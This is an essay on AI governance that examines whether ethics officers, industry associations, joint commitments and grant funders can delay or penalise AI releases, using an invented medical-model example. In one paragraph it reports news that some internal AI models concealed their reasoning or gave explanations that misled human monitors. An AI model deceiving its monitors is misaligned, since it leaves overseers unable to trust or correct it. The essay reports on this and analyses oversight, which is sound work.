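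The directive can also protect somebody who goes public if they have already reported to an authority that did not act in time, or if they have good reason to believe there is an obvious or imminent danger to the public. But the report must be about a breach of law. A researcher who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release has no right to publish company secrets to prove it.

In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly questioning whether their companies could safely release the most advanced models in development. Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that some internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving explanations that misled human monitors. Some researchers wanted their companies to restrict access to such models. Others questioned whether to keep training more capable models before safety methods improved.

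These concerns deserve attention because they come from people close to the models, but an anonymous news report is a poor substitute for recorded dissent. It doesn't show how many employees objected, which model each one meant, or whether managers had answered. If either company releases one of these models and something goes wrong, outsiders may not be able to tell whether anyone had warned about that fault.

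David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is easier to assess because he gave his name. He had led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with each major launch, including GPT-6 Astra's. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His criticism was mainly about culture, so it does not show that he opposed a particular release. Still, nothing in OpenAI's announcements about Astra suggested that the person responsible for explaining its safety might have such serious doubts about the company.

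Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that each described being given a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but did not say what it was. Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the dismissals arose from an investigation into leaks.

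A colleague deciding whether to write down an objection will notice that three safety researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI and that nobody outside can tell why, though the company may have had a good reason that it can't discuss. Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly and openly, and argues that companies listen because they are afraid of losing talented staff. That fear gives a large group considerable influence, but it offers much less protection to the first person who speaks.

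### What should a record contain?

A useful record has to let somebody who wasn't in the room understand the objection and check whether the organisation answered it. This invented record for the medical model shows the fields that it needs:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 3 of the medical model, for use by hospital doctors |
| Date | March 2, eight days before the planned release |
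| Who objected | The ethics officer and four of the ten ethics board members |
| Objection and evidence | The model recommended a dangerous dose in 3 of 1,000 test questions |
| What would resolve it | The model looks up doses in a reference table, and a repeat of the test finds no dangerous dose |
| What they had not seen | Test results for children |
| Answer | The chief executive wrote on March 6 that hospital pharmacists check every dose before a patient receives it |
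| Changes of mind | One board member withdrew her objection on March 7 after reading the pharmacists' procedure; her original statement stays in the record |
| Who received it | The directors' safety committee on March 6; the public receives a summary on the day of release |
| Follow-up | The company compares the objection with reported dosing errors after 90 days |

The entry for changes of mind would have prevented the confusion over Anthropic's survey. The entry for missing information matters because advisers may object less strongly when they don't know what information they lack. Few organisations seem to plan a follow-up, but without one nobody learns whether objectors tend to be right. After 20 releases, a company could check whether the faults its ethics officer had warned about appeared, and weigh the next warning accordingly.

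The strongest argument against publishing these records is that people speak less frankly when they expect strangers to read what they say. A board member might keep a half-formed worry to herself, or a manager might hold the real discussion outside the meeting to keep it out of the minutes. Lawyers may also discourage written objections, because an injured patient could use them in court as evidence that the company knew about a fault. Publication might even produce too many objections, if employees recorded every small doubt to protect themselves.

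Some details should stay private. A public explanation of how a model could help make a pathogen might help someone make one, and a description of a security weakness might help a thief steal the model. METR accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions in the Opus 4.6 report as reasonable, though it thought the company could have revealed part of one passage with little downside.

A company can use secrecy to hide an embarrassing objection as easily as one that would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't tell which it has hidden unless someone independent has read the full record. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions publicly addresses this problem fairly well, because METR can warn readers that something important is missing without revealing it.

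A company could keep the full discussion confidential but publish the number of objectors, the general subject of their objection and the chief executive's answer on the day of release. It could publish the detailed reasons a year later, when less of the information would still be sensitive. Objectors should decide whether to give their names, because employees usually risk more than outside experts. Objectors should also read the summary before publication, so they can correct it if the company has misunderstood them or counted their silence as agreement.

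## Can an association of AI organisations stop a member from going ahead?

An association of AI organisations usually can't stop a member from releasing a system. Each member is a legally separate organisation, so its own executives and directors make the decision. Suppose the company behind the medical model belongs to an association whose ethics officer objects to the dosing fault. The company could release the model the same day it received the objection, unless it had signed a contract promising to wait. The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance, three well-known associations, do not appear to require such a contract.

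### Why members keep the final decision

A company could give an association a veto by contract, just as it can bind itself to an outside ethics board. Getting companies to sign is harder, because membership is voluntary and a company that expects to lose an argument can stay out or leave before the vote. A strict association is therefore likely to lose the members whose releases concern it most, leaving those that would have listened anyway.

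Competition law also limits what an association can do when its members are rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint promise to slow AI development can count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Suppose five companies agree not to sell a medical model before September. Patients may be safer, but each company also gains a guarantee that its competitors won't start selling one first.

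An association takes much less legal risk by sharing a warning. American antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI, but cautions that it doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. An association could therefore tell every member that models of this kind get doses wrong, and each could decide on its own to wait. If members agreed on a common release date, their legal position would be much less certain.

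AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with each other. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Lehane may well be right about conversations, but his view doesn't address whether companies would need an exemption to agree to slow down.

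Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers also had doubts. This suspicion is reasonable because the companies that want to coordinate are already ahead. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law was enough.

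This uncertainty is a respectable reason for companies not to bind one another, but it is also convenient for them. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. Companies can also use the department's business-review process to ask in advance how it views a particular plan. A favourable answer would not rule out a private lawsuit, and Holland & Knight warn that the existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

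If an association's board consists of a member's competitors, they can keep a rival product off the market by voting to halt its release. A decision by an ethics officer with no stake in any of the companies would arouse much less suspicion.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016, brings technology companies together with universities and campaign groups. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025). Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The board started with six company seats, one of which Google and DeepMind shared, and six non-profit directors.

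About five years after its founding, the Partnership on AI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that its board would grow to 18 members. If the board were evenly split, neither side could win a majority at a full meeting without the vote of at least one director from the other.

These votes concern the Partnership itself, though. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the directors oversee its general strategy and approve applications from new partners. They don't decide the outcome of individual projects, which makes it harder for a founding company to suppress a recommendation that would hurt its profits. The rules don't mention any power over a member's products.

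Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted outright bans on technologies that enable mass surveillance, such as face recognition, and thought the members' views differed too widely for the Partnership to produce work that Access Now could use.

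The dispute over bans was probably unavoidable, since an association that includes companies selling a technology is unlikely to call for a ban on it. The complaint about influence is more damaging, because the companies could have consulted civil society without accepting any ban. But it is one member's view, and the letter contains no example of a company that ignored the Partnership's advice. The companies also don't appear to have promised to follow that advice.

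### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its executive director, Chris Meserole, leads it under an operating board of representatives from the member companies, and member fees fund it. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum does not balance company directors with non-profit ones. Any decision by the board to discipline a member would therefore fall to that member's competitors, which may later want the same freedom to go ahead.

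The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company joining the Forum to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, to acknowledge publicly that such models carry risks, and to be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum also looks for a record of commitment to safety. It does not appear to have published a rule for expelling a member that abandons that commitment, although its bylaws may contain one.

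The Forum has also broadened its definition of frontier models so that more organisations can contribute. Its 2023 launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined them as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. A broader definition is sensible if the aim is to spread good safety practice, but a body trying to attract members has little reason to threaten them with expulsion.

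### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance promotes openly available AI through two linked non-profit bodies, a charity and a trade association, each with its own board. It divides projects into three kinds according to who controls them:

- Member Projects stay entirely under the member's management.
- Supported Projects also stay under the member's control, but the Alliance may help with tasks such as marketing or red teaming.
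- Managed Projects belong to the Alliance, which runs them itself.

Suppose the medical model were a Supported Project. The company would have to meet requirements on transparency, licensing and conduct. If it broke them, the Alliance could use its resources to arrange a remedy, with approval from its boards or their delegates. The Alliance could also end its support at any time. But its rules don't let it order the company to withdraw the model, and ending support could make matters worse. If the support included red teaming, the company would lose testers who might have found the next fault.

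The Alliance has more control over a Managed Project, but it normally publishes the work under a licence that lets anyone copy and use it. If the Alliance cancelled the next version over a safety concern, a member could build its own version from the last published one.

The Alliance would also struggle to review a member's product before release. Partly to comply with competition law, participants must keep confidential information out of its projects and discussions, so the Alliance could hardly study a company's private test results. It gives project leaders a reminder to read or show at formal meetings, which states that taking part does not "restrict the use or sale of any technology", so members are told that they remain free to proceed.

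### Ethics Nexus, a proposal

Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, proposes a charity through which competing AI companies and outside researchers would share safety research. The white paper, from April 2025, is a plan and not the charter of a working association. It gives the main bodies these roles:

- The board of directors has ultimate responsibility for keeping Ethics Nexus to its purpose.
- The ethics committee gives guidance on ethical questions, including what research to disclose.
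- The technical advisory committee guides research priorities and methods.
- The member council gives feedback on the members' behalf. Each member's representation depends on how much research it contributes.

The council's weighting rewards members that share their work, but it could concentrate influence. Under strict proportionality, a large company that supplied 60% of the research would get 60% of the seats. Albert wants to prevent any member from dominating the council but doesn't propose a cap.

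Section 5.1 of the white paper plans for fewer than ten employees, who would combine research findings, run secure systems, recruit members and handle administration. The plan doesn't include an ethics officer. The white paper also has no rule for overriding the ethics committee, recording dissent or dealing with a member that deploys a system the committee considers unsafe. There does not appear to be a later version that adds any of these.

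The gaps make sense in a plan for exchanging research, and the main sanction serves the same purpose. A member that doesn't regularly share valuable work may drop to a lower tier, with less access to sensitive research, or lose its membership. A company could release a dangerous model and keep its standing as long as it continued to share valuable work.

Ethics Nexus would be able to overrule a member on one matter, which is who can read a paper. Contributors would choose their readers, but Ethics Nexus could move a paper to a more restricted tier if it thought the paper too dangerous for those readers. It could not open a paper to a wider audience without the author's approval.

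Albert also calls the tiers non-binding, so it's unclear how firm this power would be. Ethics Nexus could at least exercise it in practice, because it would run the system that holds the papers, but it would have no control over a member's products. A new power over deployments would probably count as an expansion of the mission, which would need a supermajority vote.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies can also make a joint promise without forming an association. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported.

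Taken alone, that is a promise to stop, but it was voluntary, and the companies added that their approaches might evolve. Each company also judges its own models, and no joint body can rule that a competitor has crossed a threshold. A company can therefore proceed by deciding that its safeguards are adequate or by changing its thresholds. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, the other signatories had no agreed procedure for objecting.

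Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that evaluating models is "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous ones. That is a little too strong, since Microsoft's reviewers got safeguards added to Copilot Cowork.

The researchers wanted regulators to be able to block releases, and suggested that Britain could make access to models a condition of operating there. A company that refused would give up a market of nearly 70 million people, whereas it can leave an association without losing any customers.

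### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

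The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. At a meeting with administration officials on December 3, they set dates for putting them in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
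| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have the controls independently assessed | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The Accord doesn't let the signatories stop one another's releases. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could hire different auditors, use different tests and both report that their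 controls were working. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could narrow these differences.

The Accord includes no commitment to let board committees halt a release, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has. Anthropic also has a safety committee of directors and has given METR wide access to its systems. The Accord therefore adds little to the formal oversight at those two companies, though it may require more of the others. Joint promises are often weak in this way because every signatory has to accept the text.

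The December dates are deadlines for setting up oversight, so it's too early to tell how well it will work. The commitment is weakest for the board committee, which has the most authority, because the companies will only "aim" to have it meet. A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would have just a month to produce anything for the committee to read.

The government may eventually turn the Accord's measures into law. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That would be around the start of February 2027.

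For now, a company that broke the Accord would mainly face embarrassment. The FTC has acted against companies that broke their public promises about privacy, so it might try the same here, but it would struggle to prove a breach of a promise as general as having "robust internal controls".

### What can an association do to a member that goes ahead?

Apart from withholding money, an association can expel the member, restrict its access to shared work or publish the objection. Expulsion sounds the most serious, but a large company may hardly notice it. Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year to the medical company in shared research and reputation, and releasing the model early would earn it an extra $30 million. Even ten years without membership would cost it only $20 million. (These figures are invented.)

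Expulsion also ends the association's regular contact with the member it most needs to influence. If rival members voted for the expulsion, the expelled company could complain that they were shutting out a competitor.

Restricting access works better when the association has something the member can't easily get elsewhere, such as unpublished research. But a company that has just released a risky product especially needs safety warnings, because its customers would suffer without them. The association would do better to take away the company's vote, committee seats and right to advertise its membership, while still telling it about new faults and attacks.

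Publicity is usually the strongest sanction, because it reaches customers, employees and regulators who have power the association lacks. It probably helped to change Axon's plans for drones. However, an association's board may hesitate to criticise a company that has a seat on the board or pays fees to the association, so the ethics officer would need the right to publish without the board's approval.

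A workable rule could be short. Members would tell the ethics officer about a planned release, and the officer would give a written opinion by a fixed date. If a member went ahead against that opinion, the association would publish the objection and the member's answer on the day of release. No AI association appears to have adopted such a rule.

Recording an objection while leaving the member free to proceed is easier to reconcile with competition law than a veto, and may be the easiest arrangement for competitors to adopt lawfully. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions and to limit the sensitive information they exchange. A company that reads an objection and then decides alone still makes its own decision, provided that the officer doesn't pass its plans to its rivals.

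A regulator can make an association's criticism much harder to ignore. American nuclear power companies have their own safety association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The Institute then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's president resigned early in 1988.

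The company might have resisted if it had faced only the Institute's criticism, but it needed the commission's agreement to restart the plant. An American AI company generally needs no such permission to release a model, so it can keep selling one even if its association objects.

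## Can funding be withheld when ethics advice is ignored?

A funder can withhold money from an organisation that ignores ethics advice if the grant agreement allows it and some of the money is still unpaid. Stanford University makes researchers answer questions about their project's risks before it releases certain AI grants. The European Union can suspend, reduce or end a research grant for a serious breach of its ethics rules. In both cases the ethics advisers only make recommendations, and the funder decides what happens to the money.

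### Four ways to use a grant

Suppose a charity is considering a $2 million grant to the company behind the medical model, and the charity's ethics officer wants the company to fix the dosing fault before doctors use the model. The charity could use the money in any of these ways:

- Refuse the grant, so the company never receives anything.
- Pay in instalments, with $1 million at the start and $1 million once the company shows that it has fixed the fault.
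- Suspend payments when a problem appears, and resume them when the company has dealt with it.
- Reclaim money that it has already paid.

Refusing a grant is legally simple because the charity hasn't promised anything yet. To suspend payments, it needs a clause in the grant agreement that allows this, or it could breach the contract itself. Reclaiming money is harder still, because the company may have spent it on salaries. The charity might then have to sue an organisation that can't pay.

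However, a refusal can influence the company only once. If the company finds another funder, the charity has no further say over the release. Paying in instalments avoids this problem, because the company still wants the second payment when it decides whether to release the model. The drawback is that a small organisation can't safely hire people with money it may not receive.

A funder also has to find out about the risk. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that public funders such as the US National Science Foundation gave applicants little incentive to mention possible harm, because their criteria focused on benefits to society. An applicant who disclosed a risk could lose to one who didn't mention it.

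### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review is a panel of Stanford academics that examines proposals for AI research grants at the university. Stanford requires every applicant to write about the risks of the proposed research. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the panel's first year. Several of them helped to design and run the panel.

They created it because an ordinary research ethics board looks at risks to the people who take part in a study. Under American rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains a surveillance system on existing images may therefore get no ethics review, even though the system could later affect millions of people.

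A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The researchers attach a statement of at least a page. It describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design of the project reduces them.
2. The funding programme judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and sends the panel the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
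4. The panel either clears the proposal or asks the researchers to respond. The exchange can go through several rounds.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding programme, which then releases the money.

The panel added the requirement about design after some early applicants named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. Panel members write their first comments anonymously because the researchers they criticise are their colleagues.

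In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals, which together made up 39% of the total. Three of the seed proposals needed more than one further round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

A review that ends up supporting every proposal could be either persuasive or lenient, and Bernstein and colleagues describe cases of each. One large project was developing AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, who would be represented in the data, and whether the system would learn to concentrate on the pupils who were easiest to keep. The researchers responded with specific commitments that somebody could check later. They promised to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, test it with diverse groups, and consult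 experts on educational equity.

The panel got less from a project on sensing stress at work. The researchers had warned that oppressive employers or governments could use the technology for surveillance, but had promised only to take privacy and users' choices seriously. When the panel asked which design features would address the risk, the researchers wrote mostly about protecting their data. After more discussion, they promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore the explanation.

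The panel can recommend that a project receive no money, though it treats this as a last resort. The funding programme kept the right to make the final decision. The panel opposed no grants that year, so the programme did not have to decide whether to refuse a project it had already picked for its scientific merit.

### What the researchers thought

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, compared with 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. All who replied to the survey were willing to go through the review again. In interviews, researchers asked for more guidance on thinking through the risks, which suggests that they did not see the process as a nuisance.

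The review probably had a little less influence than these results suggest. If none of the 12 researchers who didn't reply had changed anything, the share reporting an influence would be about 38%. Some researchers said they had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review, so they were an unusually receptive group. The survey also left out the large projects, all of which the panel had questioned. The researchers were judging their own projects, so the survey can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

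The arrangement has lasted, which suggests that researchers tolerate it. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* that the review had been a condition of research grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) for five years, and urged the NSF to encourage similar reflection in its own grantmaking. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects, alongside merit and fit with the institute's priorities.

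The funding at stake can be quite small. Stanford HAI's *Seed Research Grants* mentions a round in which 32 teams shared $2.37 million, or about $74,000 each. A professor might make an effort to get a grant of that size, but an AI company wouldn't change its plans for one.

The review also happens before the research starts, so it can shape a project but can't stop somebody from deploying the result. The designers planned to check each project's commitments once a year, as part of the researchers' annual report to the funder. That would catch a team that dropped a commitment during the grant, but not a company that read the published paper and built its own version.

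Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a similar review inside a company could control other resources, such as permission to hire staff. For example, the medical model's team might have to satisfy the ethics officer before it could recruit five more engineers. The chief executive could still overrule the officer, but the team would have to deal with the objection while planning the work, when changes are easiest to make.

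### When the European Union requires an ethics adviser

Every proposal shortlisted for Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, must go through an ethics check before a grant is signed. Applicants first assess their own project against a list of subjects that includes AI and the possible misuse of results. Independent experts then help the European Commission screen the proposal. In the previous programme, Horizon 2020, a full screening involved at least two outside experts, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

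Most outcomes of a Horizon Europe ethics appraisal allow the project to go ahead in some form. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) explains that the screening can clear a proposal, clear it with conditions, or send it for a deeper assessment if the issues are serious or complex. That assessment can add requirements to the grant agreement. If a proposal still fails after a second assessment, the EU can't fund it.

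The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* suggests appointing an ethics adviser, or a board of several experts, for projects with several ethical concerns or with complex ones. Its examples include AI that involves cooperation between people and machines. The EU can turn this suggestion into a condition of funding.

The European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023) says that an adviser required by the ethics review must come from outside the project and the departments running it, and must have no conflict of interest. The review's report explains why the project needs an adviser, what the adviser should cover, and how often the adviser must report. The rules are looser for advisers whom applicants appoint voluntarily, though choosing someone independent may spare the applicant from appointing a second one.

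The adviser makes recommendations to the project and, if the review requires the adviser, may also have to report independently to the Commission or another EU funding body. This is a considerable advantage over most ethics officers at AI companies, whose objections reach an outside authority only if somebody passes them on.

The adviser can also ask the Commission to investigate, including when the work takes place outside the EU. The investigation can take several forms:

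- An ethics check is the lightest, and the Commission's own staff carry it out.
- An ethics review can involve up to five outside experts and a visit to the site.
- An ethics audit is for substantial breaches of ethical principles, research integrity or the law.

Any of these can lead to changes in the grant agreement, and in a severe case the Commission can reduce or end the grant. The adviser starts the process but has no vote on the funding.

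Advisers must keep what they learn confidential unless the project or the funder gives written permission. An adviser who objects can go directly to the funder but normally can't warn the public.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers through the same programme, follows this process with small adaptations. According to the ERC's *Ethics guidance*, Horizon Europe leaves researchers to manage ordinary ethical issues themselves and keep the paperwork on file. The council puts ethics tasks into the contract only in serious or complex cases, though it may ask for an adviser or a board. In exceptional cases, it may require changes to a project's scope, aims or methods.

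### How the EU can suspend, reduce or reclaim a grant

The European Commission's *EU Grants* (version dated June 1, 2026) is the model agreement for Horizon Europe. Article 14 requires projects to meet "the highest ethical standards" and follow the law, and allows the funder to reduce the grant if a participant doesn't comply. An annex adds that participants must meet any requirements set by the ethics panels and obtain the necessary approvals before they start work that raises ethical issues.

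These articles give the funder its powers over the money:

| Article | What the funder can do | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Recover money that it has overpaid | When a participant leaves, at the final payment or afterwards |
| 28 | Reduce the grant, in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted | When a participant leaves, at the final payment or afterwards |
| 30 | Suspend payments, wholly or partly | At any time, if it finds or suspects a serious breach |
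| 31 | Suspend the grant itself, so that the EU won't cover the cost of work done in the meantime | If it finds or suspects a serious breach |
| 32 | End the whole grant or one participant's part in it | If a participant has committed a serious breach |

The agreement lists a breach of ethics rules as an example of a serious breach. Before suspending payments or ending a grant, the funder must send a letter with its reasons and give the participant 30 days to reply. That is fair to a participant who has done nothing wrong, but a company could release a model on the first day of that period and have users for weeks before the funder decided anything.

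Suppose the EU awards a company a grant of €2 million and pays €1.7 million of it before the project ends. The funder then finds a serious breach and reduces the grant by 25%, to €1.5 million. Instead of receiving the last €300,000, the company has to pay back €200,000. (These figures are invented, and assume that the EU accepts all of the company's costs.)

Advance payments remain the EU's property until the final payment, which makes the money easier to recover. The EU can also deduct what a participant owes from later advances. Organisations that depend on EU grants have more to lose, because a serious breach that is systemic or recurrent can affect their other EU grants too.

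Large projects often involve several organisations. If one company in a group of six breaks the ethics rules, the agreement lets the funder suspend that company's payments and keep paying the other five. Each participant is in principle responsible only for its own debts. An association could copy this approach, because its other members shouldn't lose money when one of them goes ahead alone.

### What the EU's conditions don't cover

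The agreement's ethics rules don't appear to treat ignoring an adviser as a breach in itself. If a company rejects an adviser's recommendation to wait, the funder still has to decide whether the company has broken a rule or requirement. This leaves room for honest disagreement, but it also lets a company reject good advice about a lawful product without risking its grant.

The conditions are also tied to the project that the EU is paying for. If a company used its grant to study how doctors read AI answers, and released the medical model with its own money, the funder might have no claim against the company over the release.

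The agreement even requires a company that received money to make its "best efforts" to exploit the results for up to four years after the project ends, either directly or by letting somebody else do so. This can mean further research as well as selling a product. If nobody has used the results after a year, the company normally has to advertise them on an EU website, though the funder can agree in writing to waive this. An adviser who thinks that nobody should deploy the system would be arguing against the company's duty to exploit the results.

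If the terms of the call for proposals allow it, the funder can also object when a participant wants to sell its results, or license them exclusively, to a company in a non-EU country that isn't associated with Horizon Europe. The participant must explain whether the deal is consistent with ethical principles, security and Europe's competitiveness. It can't complete the deal while the funder is considering it or if the funder objects. This power extends beyond the research to who gets the technology, but it doesn't cover whether the participant can use it.

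### MESA's advisory board

Sometimes a funder helps bring about an ethics board that then has no influence over the funding. MESA is an American research computing project that will let outside researchers use its prototype, and its work includes AI agents. According to MESA's *AI Ethics Advisory Board*, the project created the board because a reviewer of its proposal to the NSF recommended one.

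The board has three or four outside experts. They review who can use the prototype, how the project handles data, and whether the AI agents are safe to deploy, including whether hidden instructions could hijack them. Their recommendations are advisory, so the project's lead researcher and Change Control Board decide whether to adopt them, and record their reasons in the minutes.

MESA plans to publish a summary of the recommendations after each meeting, without revealing which members made them. This gives the experts a written answer and the public some idea of what they advised, which is more than most of the AI companies offer. But the charter doesn't require the board to report to the NSF, and it doesn't tie any payment to the advice. If the project's leaders rejected a warning about an unsafe agent, the NSF might learn of it only by reading the website.

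The review schedule also limits the board. Formal reviews take place in months 3, 9, 15 and 21 of a two-year award, so an agent deployed in month 10 could run for five months before the next one. The project also pays the experts' fees and travel from its own budget. That budget covers the full two years, which gives the experts some protection against cuts like those Meta reportedly made to the Oversight Board's funding.

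The NSF could have made this board much stronger without giving it a veto, by asking to receive every rejected recommendation and paying the second year's money only after reading the project's reasons.

### One refusal from start to end

An association of AI organisations could combine an ethics officer's advice, a vote by its directors, a record of dissent and a financial penalty in one charter. No AI association appears to have published such a charter, so the following example is invented.

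The association has seven directors and one ethics officer. It has awarded a member $2 million to develop the medical model and paid the first $1 million. The grant agreement lets it withhold the rest if the member deploys a system against the association's final advice.

The officer reads the test results, finds the dosing fault and advises against the deployment. Under the charter, the directors can override this advice only if at least five of the seven agree. Four vote to proceed and three to wait. Although a majority supports the deployment, the override fails by one vote and the officer's advice stands.

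The member's own directors vote to release the model anyway, and the association can't stop them. The association files the officer's objection, the four-to-three vote, the reasons on both sides and the member's answer. It then tells the member that it won't pay the second $1 million.

How much this hurts depends on the size of the member:

| | Small research group | Large company |
|---|---|---|
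| Annual budget | $4 million | $100 million |
| Payment withheld | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of the budget | 25% | 1% |
| Share if the association had withheld the whole grant | 50% | 2% |

If the research group spends $160,000 a year on each employee, it has about 25 people, and the withheld payment would have covered six of them. Its director would think very hard before losing a quarter of the staff to release a model earlier. The large company could replace the money from its ordinary budget. If releasing the model before fixing it would earn an extra $3 million, the company would still be $2 million better off after losing the payment.

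A larger grant would not help much unless it was very large. The association would have to withhold $25 million to take away 25% of the bigger company's budget, and few associations could afford to offer that much. Withholding money therefore works mainly on organisations that depend on the funder, and the companies with the most powerful models often need the money least.

The penalty is also weaker if the member doubts that the association will carry it out. A member that sees an even chance of being paid anyway stands to lose only $500,000 on average. If the charter lets a simple majority decide on payments, the four directors who wanted to proceed could vote the next day to pay the second $1 million, and the member will have ignored the advice without losing any money. The charter should make the withholding automatic and require the same five votes to restore the money as to override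 the officer.

Directors with an interest in the result, including those from rival companies, also need to stay out of the vote. If one of the four worked for the member, excluding that director would leave three votes on each side. The charter would have to specify whether an override still needs five votes or five-sevenths of those who can vote, which is also five when six remain.

The association shouldn't profit from withholding the money either. If it can spend the $1 million on its own staff, the member will suspect that it withheld the money for reasons other than patient safety. It could put the money in a separate account for a fixed period, such as a year, and then give it to other safety research if the member has done nothing about the fault.

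Withholding everything could also make patients less safe, because some of the second payment might have paid for engineers to make the model look up doses in a reference table. The association could keep paying for that work and withhold only the part that supports the product's launch. Or it could promise the full $1 million once the member has repaired the model and a repeat test finds no dangerous doses. The model would already be in hospitals by then, but the member would still have a reason to fix it.
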